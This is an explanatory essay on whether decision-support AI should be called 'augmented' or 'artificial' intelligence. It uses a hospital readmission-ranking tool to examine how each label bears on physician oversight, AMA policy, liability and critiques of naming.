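# Augmented or artificial intelligence: what to call AI that informs human decisions, and what the name changes about oversight

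## What the two words mean and which systems are in dispute

Augmented intelligence is a name for artificial intelligence (AI) that stresses its role in assisting human judgement rather than replacing it. People use the term mostly for software that sorts, scores or summarises information but leaves a person to decide and act. They disagree about whether such systems need a separate name and how the name affects human oversight, meaning the arrangements that let a person understand, question, correct or stop what a system does.

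A hospital with 400 inpatients might use a software tool that reads their records and estimates each patient's risk of readmission, which is the chance of returning to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The tool shows a physician a ranked list of the 40 patients at highest estimated risk, with reasons beside each name, such as two earlier admissions in the same year. The physician reads the list and decides who gets follow-up care, perhaps a nurse's phone call or an early clinic appointment. In this example, the physician is the reviewer, the person who receives the system's output and formally makes the decision.

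*Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool of this kind inside the patient record system at Duke University. *Decision support through risk cost estimation in 30-day hospital unplanned readmission* (Arnal, Pons-Suñer and colleagues, 2022), from Valencia, proposes ordering patients by a severity score to guide discharge decisions and the use of clinical resources.

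### Where the terms come from

The phrase "artificial intelligence" goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a request for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". None of the seven research topics they listed concerns a person working alongside the machine.

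The 1955 Dartmouth wording defines artificial intelligence by what a machine can do, so the readmission tool qualifies. Clinicians use intelligence to judge who is likely to fall ill again, and the tool simulates that judgment. It still qualifies when a physician reads the result, because the wording does not require a system to work alone. Writers who contrast AI with human augmentation often take "artificial" to include that requirement.

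The other lineage began at almost the same time and in the same circle. Ashby (1956) wrote *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* for a volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two of the Dartmouth proposers. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He asked whether machines could amplify the human intellect as they had long amplified the power of human muscles. He thought they could, because he took intelligence to be largely a matter of appropriate selection, or picking the right item out of many possible ones.

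Elsewhere that year Ashby compared amplifiers with cranes. The driver moves a lever, and the engine supplies nearly all the force that lifts the load. The crane's designer sees no real amplification, only a supplement from another source of power, while the person on the quay who wants ships loaded sees amplification. Ashby considered both views right. An amplifier in his sense does most of the work itself, and the tool in the hospital amplifies the physician's selection by making a much larger one beforehand.

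*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave the human partner more to do. Licklider, an American psychologist, had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. This was thin evidence, as he admitted, because he had observed only himself, but it fitted the division of labour he proposed. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares a decision. He also expected computers to do some diagnosis, match patterns and recognise what is relevant, though with a "clearly secondary status".

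The readmission tool departs from this division because its main job is to recognise which patients are relevant, and it does so before the physician looks. Licklider used the phrase "humanly extended machines" for systems that designers had intended to be fully automatic but that fell short, so that the people who remain are there "more to help than to be helped". He did not count this arrangement as symbiosis. The present dispute is roughly about whether the physician with the list is a partner or one of the people who remain. Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

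Engelbart (1962) made the verb "augment" the centre of a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office. He used it to mean increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a hillside, asks for the view from the road, moves the structure and looks again. When he checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect starts every step, whereas in the hospital the list arrives first and the physician responds to it.

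Engelbart also treated a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as one system, which he wanted to improve as a whole. By that standard, no software augments anyone on its own. The same ranked list may augment a physician who knows what the score leaves out and has time to look further, but do little for a colleague who lacks that knowledge and time.

### Function, role and label

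The hospital in the example has installed decision support, a plainer term for software that gives a person information, scores or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to that person. The dispute is about systems that fit this definition. A program that used the same scores to book appointments without asking anyone would fall outside it, whatever its makers called it. Clyde Holsapple and Andrew Whinston were probably the first to write of "intelligent" decision-support systems, in the late 1970s.

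Arguments about decision support often fail to distinguish a system's function, role and label, each of which can change independently of the others. The function is what the system does. The role is what the organisation allows its output to determine. The label is the word or phrase somebody uses to present it to users, the public or a regulator.

A lung-disease app in Texas has nearly the same function as the tool in the example but a stronger role. In *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission*, Wang and colleagues at Houston Methodist Hospital describe software that turns four inputs into a risk score for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and returns each patient's percentile rank. The hospital then gave care according to the score, so a high score brought a patient extra care, whereas in the example it brings a place on a list. The 30-day readmission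 rate fell from 8.6% (73 of 847 admissions) in 2015 and 2016, before the app, to 6.2% (111 of 1,778) from January 2017 to July 2020. The rate among low-risk patients barely changed, from 3.9% to 3.6%, while *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, a systematic review, reports a 48% fall in the high-risk group. Because the app and the care plan were introduced together, and the comparison is with earlier years at the same hospital, the figures don't show how much of the effect came from the score and how much from the extra care.

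Even when a tool's function is clear, hospitals may still have to decide its role, and that choice could change how much the same score influences decisions. *Barriers and Enablers for Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Tool* draws on interviews about a readmission tool for patients with heart failure. Interviewees saw uses for it in prioritising patients, reducing uncertainty and coordinating work between care units. But the study concludes that the tool's primary use, such as setting priorities or planning treatment, still needs careful thought, and that the tool would be most valuable throughout the admission rather than only at discharge.

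Labels vary about as freely. The Duke team's title uses "clinical decision support tool" and doesn't mention AI. The Houston pathway is "AI-driven". Arnal and colleagues describe their models as "aiding tools". *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a scoping review, lists a readmission tool that Romero-Brufau and colleagues tested in one hospital, with similar hospitals for comparison, and presented in 2020 as "AI-based clinical decision support". None of these titles contains "augmented intelligence". Giving any of the tools that name would not change its code or its scores. But people might treat the scores differently, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

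### Four stages of automation

"It assists" and "it decides" are too coarse to describe what a system does. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier placed automation on a single scale of ten levels, on which more automation meant less human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also divided the work into four stages that a machine may take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, so a system may do nearly all of one stage and none of the next.

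| Stage | In the readmission example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting diagnoses, test results and past admissions from 400 records | The tool, almost entirely |
| Analysing it | Estimating 400 risks, ranking them, attaching reasons | The tool, almost entirely |
| Choosing an action | Deciding which patients get follow-up care | The physician, with the list in view |
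| Carrying it out | Making the calls and appointments | Hospital staff |

"The human decides" accurately describes the choice stage. The physician may give follow-up care to all 40 patients on the list or to none of them, and may disregard the ranking. But the physician has made no decision about the 360 patients who are not on the list. The physician could open their records too, though that would mean doing by hand the work that the hospital installed the tool to save. The physician's job has changed from looking for patients at risk to checking a selection of them, which is an example of what Parasuraman and colleagues warn about when they say that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

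The length of the list is harder to classify. Ranking is analysis, but stopping at 40 is closer to a choice because the scores don't determine that number. Somebody chose it when the hospital set up the tool, perhaps based on how many patients the follow-up staff could manage, and it affects the work of every physician who opens the list.

How much the omitted patients matter depends on the quality of the ranking. The systematic review of readmission models includes a study by Nguyen and colleagues that compared physicians' forecasts with those of a model that used electronic health records, over 1,183 hospitalisations at Parkland Hospital in Dallas. The two combined reached a C-statistic of 0.70, better than either alone. The C-statistic is the chance that, given one patient who was readmitted and one who was not, the forecast gave the higher risk to the one who was readmitted; 0.5 is no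 better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. At 0.70, the forecast gets about three in ten such pairs wrong.

For a rough estimate, suppose that 34 of the 400 patients will return within 30 days, about the rate Houston recorded before its app, and that the scores of those who return and those who do not follow bell curves of equal width. A ranking with a C-statistic of 0.70 then puts about 9 of the 34 in the top 40. At 0.77, the figure the review gives for the Houston model on its validation patients, it puts about 12 there. In either case, more than 20 of the patients who return are among the other 360, so reading the list of 40 more carefully will not find them.

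The Dallas result also supports the other side. Adding physicians' forecasts to the model's improved on the model's alone, so physicians evidently have knowledge that the model lacks, which is a good reason to keep them involved. But the point at which they become involved also matters, because a physician who sees only the top 40 can add that knowledge for only a tenth of the inpatients.

The four stages describe how tasks are divided better than they predict behaviour. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type, which start from human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The table assigns the choice to the physician but does not show whether the physician weighs each name or accepts the list from the top down.

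The American Medical Association, IBM and others call these systems augmented intelligence because they think the term describes the purpose correctly and keeps the professional in charge. The association defines the term by AI's assistive role. Critics would keep "artificial" or name the function, such as a readmission-risk score, because they think "augmented" draws attention to the final choice and away from the information gathering and analysis before it. The two sides disagree about who is responsible when an assisted decision goes wrong, how much of the decision the human really makes, what human review achieves, whether the name changes how much people trust the output, and whether legal duties depend on the name or the function.

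## The case for calling these systems augmented

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, has adopted "augmented intelligence" as its official term. The AMA calls it "a conceptualization of artificial intelligence", so the term refers to a view of what AI is for, not a separate kind of software. The AMA has been making policy based on that view since 2018.

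### The American Medical Association, 2018 to 2026

The AMA's board of trustees argued for the term "augmented intelligence" in a report to the association's annual meeting in June 2018. Madara (2018), then the AMA's chief executive, enclosed the report in a letter to the National Science Foundation that October. The board accepted that people call these computational methods artificial intelligence, but it considered "augmented" more appropriate in health care because clinicians make better decisions when they work with the methods.

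The board also had practical motives. The AMA had no policy on AI, which the board believed put the association at "a strategic disadvantage" in public debate. The board also drew on industry. Its report quotes a technology company, identified in a footnote as IBM, that was already "guided by the term 'augmented intelligence'", and the AMA's councils had met experts from IBM's Watson business the year before.

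The House of Delegates, the body of physicians that sets AMA policy, adopted its first AI policy, H-480.940, at the 2018 meeting. The policy committed the AMA to promoting AI that is transparent, clinically validated and designed around its users, and to involving practising physicians in design, but it did not require a physician to make the decision.

The delegates added that requirement later. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for the 2026 meeting, reprints the policies in full. H-480.939, from 2019, covers oversight, payment and liability, and its current text states that AI "is designed to enhance human intelligence" rather than replace it. A longer policy from late 2024, H-480.931, calls for "qualified human intervention points" in any clinical decision that AI influences. In the AMA's surveys, the share of physicians who used some type of AI in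 practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024.

In June 2026 the delegates went further than the board's mostly descriptive account of AI in 2018. They adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). They told the AMA's leaders to seek laws under which AI tools would be "used at the direction of the treating physician", a phrase from the resolution quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). They also opposed insurers' use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of physicians' review when deciding what to cover, and called for review tools to be audited every year and whenever their model, training data or guidelines change significantly.

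### IBM, Mayo Clinic and Thinking Machines

IBM adopted the term before the AMA did. In 2016 the White House asked for information on how to prepare for AI. *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Banavar, 2016) summarised IBM's reply as saying that AI systems "are augmenting human intelligence in every field". In the reply's closing remarks, printed by the technology news site WRAL TechWire, IBM urged policymakers to pursue "Intelligence Augmentation" and predicted that the software would progress gradually from tool to assistant, collaborator, coach and mediator. A coach directs the person being coached, so IBM, like Licklider, expected the machine's share of the partnership to grow.

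In January 2017, IBM published *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, a set of principles stating that the purpose of its AI was "to augment human intelligence". IBM based this on science as well as principle, arguing that such systems would not realistically attain "consciousness or independent agency". At Davos that week, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said that the choice was not "man or machine" and that the human needed to stay in control (WRAL TechWire, *IBM CEO lays out AI development principles*, 2017). An IBM speaker later gave a simpler reason for the phrase, the principle that humans should make the decisions (Technology Magazine, 2023).

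Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has used the variant "augmented human intelligence" (AHI), according to HealthExec's *Name game*, which reports on a survey of clinic staff. But Mayo Clinic's *The Growing Role of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) uses the ordinary term in its title. In Mayo Clinic's *Artificial Intelligence won’t replace your doctors, but it could make them better*, Mayo biostatistician Rickey Carter argues that AI can assist doctors, without giving it a special name. Carter expects health professionals to delegate parts of their job to computers and spend the time saved with patients. On this view, a machine can replace a person at some tasks and still help that person with the whole job.

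The AI company Thinking Machines defends a similar aim in different words. Its July 2026 manifesto, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, says the company wants AI that "extends human will and judgment". The news agency ANI summed up the manifesto as *AI Should Amplify, Not Replace Human Judgment* (2026), but "amplify" is the agency's word. The company's main argument is that much of what people need to know at work is local, unwritten and constantly changing, so a system trained elsewhere will lack it. A physician might know that a patient's daughter is about to move in and help with medicines, which the patient's record doesn't show. The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, and says that machines should do whatever they can do reliably on their own. It has a commercial interest in the argument because it offers tools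 for customising models.

These statements mix four arguments for "augmented", each of which depends on different facts: the word describes the systems accurately, gives designers a target, calms people's fear of being replaced, and sets a norm that a professional must decide.

### Whether the description is true

"Augmented" is an accurate description only if the systems leave the decision to a person. In an AMA article that eHealth Initiative reposted as *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then chair of the AMA's board, said that in health care "machines are not acting alone". The readmission tool does leave the decision to a person, at least formally.

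The board's 2018 reasoning was meant to cover much more than decision support, but it is flawed because a system's breadth does not determine who decides. The board took a distinction from a bill then before Congress between general AI, which would match humans across the whole range of intelligent behaviour, and narrow AI, which handles a specific application. Three experts had told a House subcommittee that general AI was decades away, so the board concluded that existing tools were narrow AI that augments human intelligence. But the bill's examples of narrow AI, which the board repeated, include self-driving vehicles, which take over from the driver. So even if general AI is decades away, it does not follow that existing tools augment human intelligence.

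One of the board's medical examples is harder to classify. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used one model to predict readmission from insurance claims before a patient arrived, and another to update the prediction every 15 minutes during the stay. If the two disagreed before discharge, the hospital used another machine-learning method to produce rules for which one took precedence. Clinicians still made the discharge decision, but software had already settled a disagreement that might have shown them that the case was uncertain.

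The AMA shortens "augmented intelligence" to "AI", the usual abbreviation for "artificial intelligence", which makes its claim that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence harder to test. If "AI" means augmented intelligence, the claim is true by definition. If it means artificial intelligence, the claim covers every AI product in medicine and is false of any product that its makers intend to work without a physician. The AMA knows that such products exist, because the same policy has a rule about the developers of "autonomous AI systems", and the AMA's billing categories for AI sort products by the work the machine does. In the 2018 letter, Madara asked federal agencies to develop a common terminology because inconsistent terms had caused difficulties in regulation and payment, and using one abbreviation for both terms adds to that problem.

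As a description, then, "augmented" fits decision support and does not fit health care AI as a whole.

### A target for designers

A team can aim to augment people even if existing products fail to do so. Using "augmented" to name this goal requires fewer assumptions than using it to describe existing systems. It requires only that designing for a person and a machine together leads to different choices from designing the machine to perform well alone, and that someone can measure whether the pair has improved.

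Santanam (2017), in *Augmented intelligence vs. artificial intelligence*, an academic comment on IBM's position, says that designers who want to augment people must pay more attention to interaction and to the points at which people exercise control. A team building a readmission tool to improve physicians' decisions, for example, would work on the accuracy of the ranking but also ask whether the reasons beside each name are useful and how easily a physician can add a patient the tool left out. The board's 2018 report praised a tool at Partners Connected Health in Boston for showing clinicians the main factors behind each cardiac patient's readmission score, because clinicians could act on that information.

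What people and machines achieve together is harder to measure. Thinking Machines complains that the common measure of AI, the length of the software tasks that models can complete by themselves, does not show this. But the company offers no common measure of joint performance either, and leaves each organisation to judge for itself. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) grants that people sometimes follow an algorithm's recommendation instead of their own reasoning and sometimes refuse good advice. A tool that performs better on its own could therefore fail to improve joint performance, and its designers cannot know whether it helps if nobody measures that performance.

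The team must also decide whose work it wants to improve. IBM's 2023 paper describes how AI that augments one employee can make a colleague's tasks obsolete. In the hospital, the list might help the physician but replace the work of a nurse who used to search the records for patients at risk.

The target is still a good one, and designers can reasonably use "augmented" as a short name for it. That alone doesn't justify giving the finished product the same name, because the product may not meet the target.

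### Calming the fear of replacement

Zillman (2017), in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*, reported that Rometty went to Davos that year partly to ease fears that AI would displace human workers entirely. IBM had already said in its reply to the White House that AI might displace jobs "to other activities" but would not replace them. WRAL TechWire reported another Davos interview in which Rometty said she wished people did not call the technology artificial intelligence, and added that "everyone's job will change".

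A calming name has some value if it keeps people from rejecting a useful tool out of unfounded fear. Experiments can test whether the name changes how people feel, and the survey of Mayo staff found no meaningful difference between the two terms. If the fear is justified, for example because a hospital plans to cut the staff who used to search the records, a reassuring name will mislead them.

Another difficulty is that some workers may need a warning more than reassurance. In a study described in IBM's 2023 paper, Dakuo Wang and colleagues asked IBM employees in data science about automation. People in each role tended to think their own work was too complex to automate and other people's was easier to automate. The argument that the name reassures workers is the weakest of the four, because a false name could reassure them just as well as a true one.

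### The norm that a professional must decide

The AMA's main argument for "augmented" is about authority. If the tool is an assistant, someone else must be in charge, and the AMA wants that person to be a physician. Having a physician in charge is justified if patients do better when a physician decides with the tool's help than when the tool decides alone, or if patients have some other good reason to want it. The physician must also be able to reject the tool's output in practice.

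The AMA has argued mainly that pairing AI with physicians improves care. When the delegates passed the first policy, Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either alone, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*. In the Dallas study of readmission forecasts, the combination did so. But this may not be true of every task, and it may stop being true of a task as models improve. Where the machine does better alone, requiring a physician to decide will harm some patients.

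A defender can answer that patients want more than accuracy. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive in 2026, said that they deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". A patient may reasonably want someone who can hear an objection, explain the choice and take responsibility for it. This is a better basis for the norm because it would still hold if models became more accurate. But the AMA would have to admit that the norm may sometimes lead to deaths or worse health, and say how much harm is acceptable. Its policy requires a qualified human in medical decisions "with few exceptions", but doesn't list the exceptions.

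The AMA's definition of a qualified human raises a different problem, because it requires a licensed physician with the training to provide "the same medical service without the aid of AI". The idea of augmentation supports having a competent person in charge, but it doesn't show that the person has to be a physician. An experienced discharge nurse might be better placed to decide which patients need a phone call at home.

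The definition also fits poorly with one of the main hopes for augmentation. In 2016 the American College of Radiology suggested that AI might relieve shortages of medical experts, and the AMA's board quoted this with approval. Tyroch hopes AI will help rural primary care physicians provide care similar to that in cities. But a family doctor who needs the software to interpret a scan could not provide the same service without it and so, on a strict reading, would not be a qualified human. The AMA's rule would limit the tools mostly to helping physicians do what they can already do, whereas Engelbart wanted tools that let people solve problems they could not solve before.

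A strength of the AMA's rule is that it calls for the physician's judgment earlier as the potential for harm increases. In the hospital example, physicians could nominate patients before seeing the ranking, or help decide how many names the list should hold. Either change would give them some influence over the 360 patients the list leaves out.

Hospitals could apply these rules, including the definition of a qualified human and the requirement that a physician be able to override the output, just as well if the AMA wrote "artificial" throughout. The word "augmented" can still serve as a short reminder of the rules, and vendors who want to remove the physician may have to justify themselves when it is used. This benefit is modest and depends on people knowing the rules.

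### What physicians gain and what they take on

A profession that calls AI its assistant keeps authority over it. Under AMA policy, medical specialty societies would set the standards for AI in their fields. The AMA also opposes requiring physicians to use AI to be licensed or paid. If an insurer's system recommended denying care, a physician in the relevant specialty would have to review the case, and the treating physician would have a chance to discuss it before the insurer denied the care. These rules could protect patients from careless denials, but they also protect physicians' control over medical work, so the AMA has an interest in them apart from their effect on care.

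Authority normally brings liability, or legal responsibility for harm, but the AMA wants to limit physicians' liability. It wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It says physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. It also says that an organisation that forces physicians to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should take all the resulting liability.

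The AMA's policy is firmest on autonomous systems, whose developers "must accept" liability that arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. For assistive tools, the policy has only its general principle, which leaves liability more open to dispute. Vendors therefore have a reason to prefer "augmented". IBM's current guidance, *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, says that AI of this kind "maintains human responsibility for decisions". Physicians may read this as respect for their professional judgment, but it also leaves responsibility with the vendor's customer.

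Physicians must also stay able to provide the service unaided, and the AMA expects them to think carefully before using a tool whose developer has not disclosed its training data, validation and limits. In *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, Gold (2026) proposed that hospital physicians also meet regularly, perhaps weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. For the readmission tool, they would review at least the 40 patients on each list, or all 400 if leaving a patient off also counts as a recommendation.

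### When practice departs from the norm

Critics can object that "augmented" describes a hope, because nobody would need laws to keep medical AI assistive if it were assistive by nature. The resolutions that physicians submitted to the AMA in 2026 are good evidence for this objection. Tyroch cites a bill in Congress that explores letting AI prescribe drugs, a Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic gained authority for AI to renew prescriptions independently, and a model law for an autonomous AI provider from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group. Tyroch asks the AMA to draft laws that would stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and would prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

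The wording of the resolutions also suggests that physicians who want to discuss AI that practises alone find the AMA's term insufficient. Tyroch introduces the technology as "artificial/augmented intelligence" but uses only "artificial intelligence" when describing what the law should forbid. Gold reverses the order to "augmented/artificial". These are individual members' proposals, not adopted policy.

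Supporters of the term can reply that a norm may be worth stating even when practice departs from it. Hospitals tell staff to wash their hands before touching a patient because staff sometimes forget, and those lapses don't make the instruction wrong. Likewise, the Utah pilot doesn't refute the AMA's view that a physician should be in charge, and it gives the AMA more reason to say so. Whyte responded to the pilot with a newspaper article calling for "meaningful oversight" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

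This reply defends the norm, but it only partly defends the name. A sign that tells staff to wash their hands is an instruction. If a hospital called its employees "the handwashing staff", visitors would reasonably assume that they do wash their hands. "Augmented intelligence" has the same fault. A patient or hospital manager who sees the phrase on a product cannot tell whether it describes how people use the product or how they should use it.

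The American Medical Association (AMA) could correct this by reserving "augmented intelligence" for systems that meet its conditions. It currently treats the term as a near-synonym for "artificial intelligence", and its *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (2025) refers to augmented intelligence as "often called artificial intelligence". If the term were reserved this way, the software in Utah would not qualify when it renewed a prescription alone. A hospital that wanted to call its readmission tool augmented would have to show that its physicians have the time and information to overrule the tool's list, including by adding patients to it.

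## The case against "augmented": keep "artificial", or name the function

Even if the AMA reserved "augmented intelligence" for tools that physicians can overrule in practice, critics would still object to the term. Some want to keep "artificial intelligence", while others want to drop both terms and name what each system does. Both groups point out that "augmented" describes how a system's makers intend it to relate to its user, not what the software does.

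Supporters define the term in much the same way. The engineering association IEEE's reference page *Augmented Intelligence* describes "a design philosophy and technical discipline" for systems in which a human remains the final decision-maker. Neither this definition nor the AMA's depends on how much gathering, scoring or ranking the software does before the human decides.

### What the word leaves out

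The hospital in the example could set up its readmission tool in several ways without changing the model. The tool could show the physician all 400 inpatients in order of bed number, with a risk score beside each name. It could show only the 40 patients with the highest scores, as it does now. Or it could show one patient at a time, with a button that orders follow-up care and brings up the next name.

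The physician makes the final decision in every version, so the hospital could call them all augmented. But with the full list, the physician can notice a score that looks too low, such as one for a man whose wife managed his medicines and has just died. With the list of 40, the physician won't see that man without searching for him. With one name at a time, the physician can't easily compare patients, and their order may determine who gets the last appointment.

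Critics therefore say that "augmented" can conceal part of the decision, because much of the result may already depend on what the software selected, ranked or left out. The physician at least sees the list, but a patient, hospital manager or regulator may know the tool only from a description. If that description mentions only the human's role, it gives them no reason to ask about the other 360 patients.

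Every short name leaves something out, which matters if the omission leads people to believe something false. "Augmented" might do so because it implies that the physician's judgment now reaches further than before. The physician does gain an estimate based on 400 records that nobody had time to read, but the reach of their judgment has also shrunk, because they now consider only 40 patients. The argument holds even if nobody meant to mislead, provided that people draw the wrong conclusion from the word, and only experiments on wording can establish whether they do.

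### One model, several roles

The same software can assist people in one place and replace them in another, so "augmented" does not seem to describe the software itself. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, reach a similar conclusion, starting from three popular business books that advised companies to augment their staff rather than automate their work. The books use "automation" to mean that a machine takes over a task, and "augmentation" to mean that people and machines work on it closely together. Raisch and Krakowski accept this distinction for a single task at a single moment, but argue that it breaks down over time and across neighbouring tasks.

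One of their cases is hiring at JP Morgan Chase. Experienced human-resources managers worked with an AI system for a year to find which characteristics of candidates predicted success at the bank, and to remove predictors that were biased or socially unacceptable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, using the criteria the managers had helped to find. The managers still had a part in hiring, but they now set the machine's objectives and choose among the candidates it suggests.

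Symrise, a fragrance company, did something similar. Its master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining links that the software found between customer types and ingredient combinations in a database of 1.7 million fragrances. The company then had the software do the first search for ideas. A perfumer now enters a customer's requirements, picks one of the proposed formulas and adjusts it with the software's help, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

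In both companies, augmentation produced the knowledge that made automation possible, and automating one task then brought the machine into the tasks before and after it. A task can also move back from automation to augmentation. If bankers come to need data-science skills that earlier employees lacked, a model built on those employees' records will make poor selections, and managers will have to work on it again.

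Raisch and Krakowski take both cases from published accounts and use them as illustrations, so the cases show that augmentation can turn into automation but not how often it does. They also limit their claim to management, but the bank's arrangement is very close to the hospital's. A manager who chooses among the machine's candidates and a physician who chooses from the machine's list both have help with the final choice but no longer draw up the options themselves.

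A hospital can change a tool's role much faster than the bank did, without changing the software. If the hospital cuts the time for reading the list from an hour to ten minutes, a physician who used to open other patients' records might just approve names from the top down.

The same use of AI can count as assistance or replacement, depending on how widely one defines the job. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Augmented AI and AMA Thinking* (2026), a post on a consultant's blog, criticises the AMA's promise that AI will augment physicians and not replace them. The author had ChatGPT collect statements of that promise, then remarked that the chatbot had replaced the author's own work on the search. It did replace the author if the job was finding quotations, but it assisted if the job was writing the post.

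A supporter could accept all this and apply "augmented" to particular uses of AI, such as its use on one ward. Someone would then have to study that ward to find out whether the label was accurate. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, reports that most radiology studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than in use by radiologists. Such studies can't show that an algorithm augments anyone, because nobody uses it to do their work.

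### Keeping "artificial"

One argument for keeping "artificial intelligence" is that people already know the term and legislators have defined it in statute. A patient who wants to know whether a machine contributed to a discharge decision will probably ask about AI, meaning artificial intelligence. If the hospital uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", the patient will find it harder to ask that question and the hospital can more easily evade it.

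The AMA itself has moved back towards the older term in its billing guidance. Its web page for *CPT Appendix S*, which sorts medical AI into categories, used to say "artificial intelligence/augmented intelligence (AI)" and now says only "artificial intelligence".

These critics also think that "artificial" works as a warning. It reminds the physician that the estimate came from a machine, which has not met the patient and might not notice an obvious mistake. "Augmented" describes the same estimate as an extension of the physician's own thinking, which the physician may be slower to question.

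The warning's effect depends on what people associate with the word, and many seem to associate it with competence. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, cite research in which people credited "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, draws on a 2021 FrameWorks Institute brief that found people thought of predictive algorithms as a kind of divination. Tucker concluded that people assume AI is smarter than they are. Physicians may think differently from the public, but someone who expects a superior intelligence has little reason to check its list.

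Bender (2026) argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" was also a marketing term from the start. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for diverse research problems that would appeal to a funder and set their project apart from cybernetics, the field in which Ashby was designing his intelligence amplifier. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) calls the name unfortunate because it promised the simulation of human thought.

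Bender adds that the term groups unrelated systems, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or match photographs, and so creates the illusion of one flexible learner. This complaint is somewhat weaker now that a single language model can translate, write programs and summarise a patient's record. It still applies to the readmission tool, which is called by the same name as those models but estimates only one risk.

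Dekeyser and Whitehead, in *What is artificial about artificial intelligence?*, object to the adjective more than the noun. "Artificial" ought to remind people that humans made the machine, but they argue that it has come to mean "non-human", which makes the machine seem free of human failings and regulating it seem futile. They would prefer "augmented", meaning an exchange in which AI informs people and people keep shaping AI, but concede that the established term is too familiar to replace entirely.

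Their main philosophical argument applies to "augmented" as much as to "artificial". They reason that all intelligence is artificial because human intelligence has always depended on technologies such as writing and libraries. By the same reasoning, all intelligence is augmented, so "augmented" is no better than "artificial" for distinguishing the readmission tool from a notebook.

Keeping "artificial" is easier to defend as a convenience than as a safeguard. The common term helps patients, hospitals and legislators recognise that they are discussing the same kind of product, but they learn no more from it than from "augmented" about the 360 patients missing from the list.

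### Naming the function

Other critics would use neither word, and their complaint is much older than the AMA's policy. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and is likely to mislead himself most of all. He should instead call the routine "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott called the flattering names "wishful mnemonics". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web essay, recounts how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later included the temptation to use them in a list of fallacies about AI.

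"Augmented" is open to the same objection. Suppose the hospital called its tool R7 and told staff only that it estimates readmission risk and displays 40 names. To learn whether R7 augments physicians, someone would have to compare their choices with and without it. A hospital that calls the tool "augmented" at installation has assumed the result of that comparison.

McDermott worried that researchers were deceiving themselves. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, worries more about what happens when their words reach other people. Specialists use "learning" or "recognition" as technical terms and know the limits of what they mean. Journalists, managers and politicians adopt the words without knowing those limits, then decide where to use a technology based on what they think it can do.

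Rehak's clearest example is a 2018 crash in California, in which a Tesla ran into a parked police car while the driver had the "Autopilot" feature on and wasn't watching the road. Rehak believes very few people would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving".

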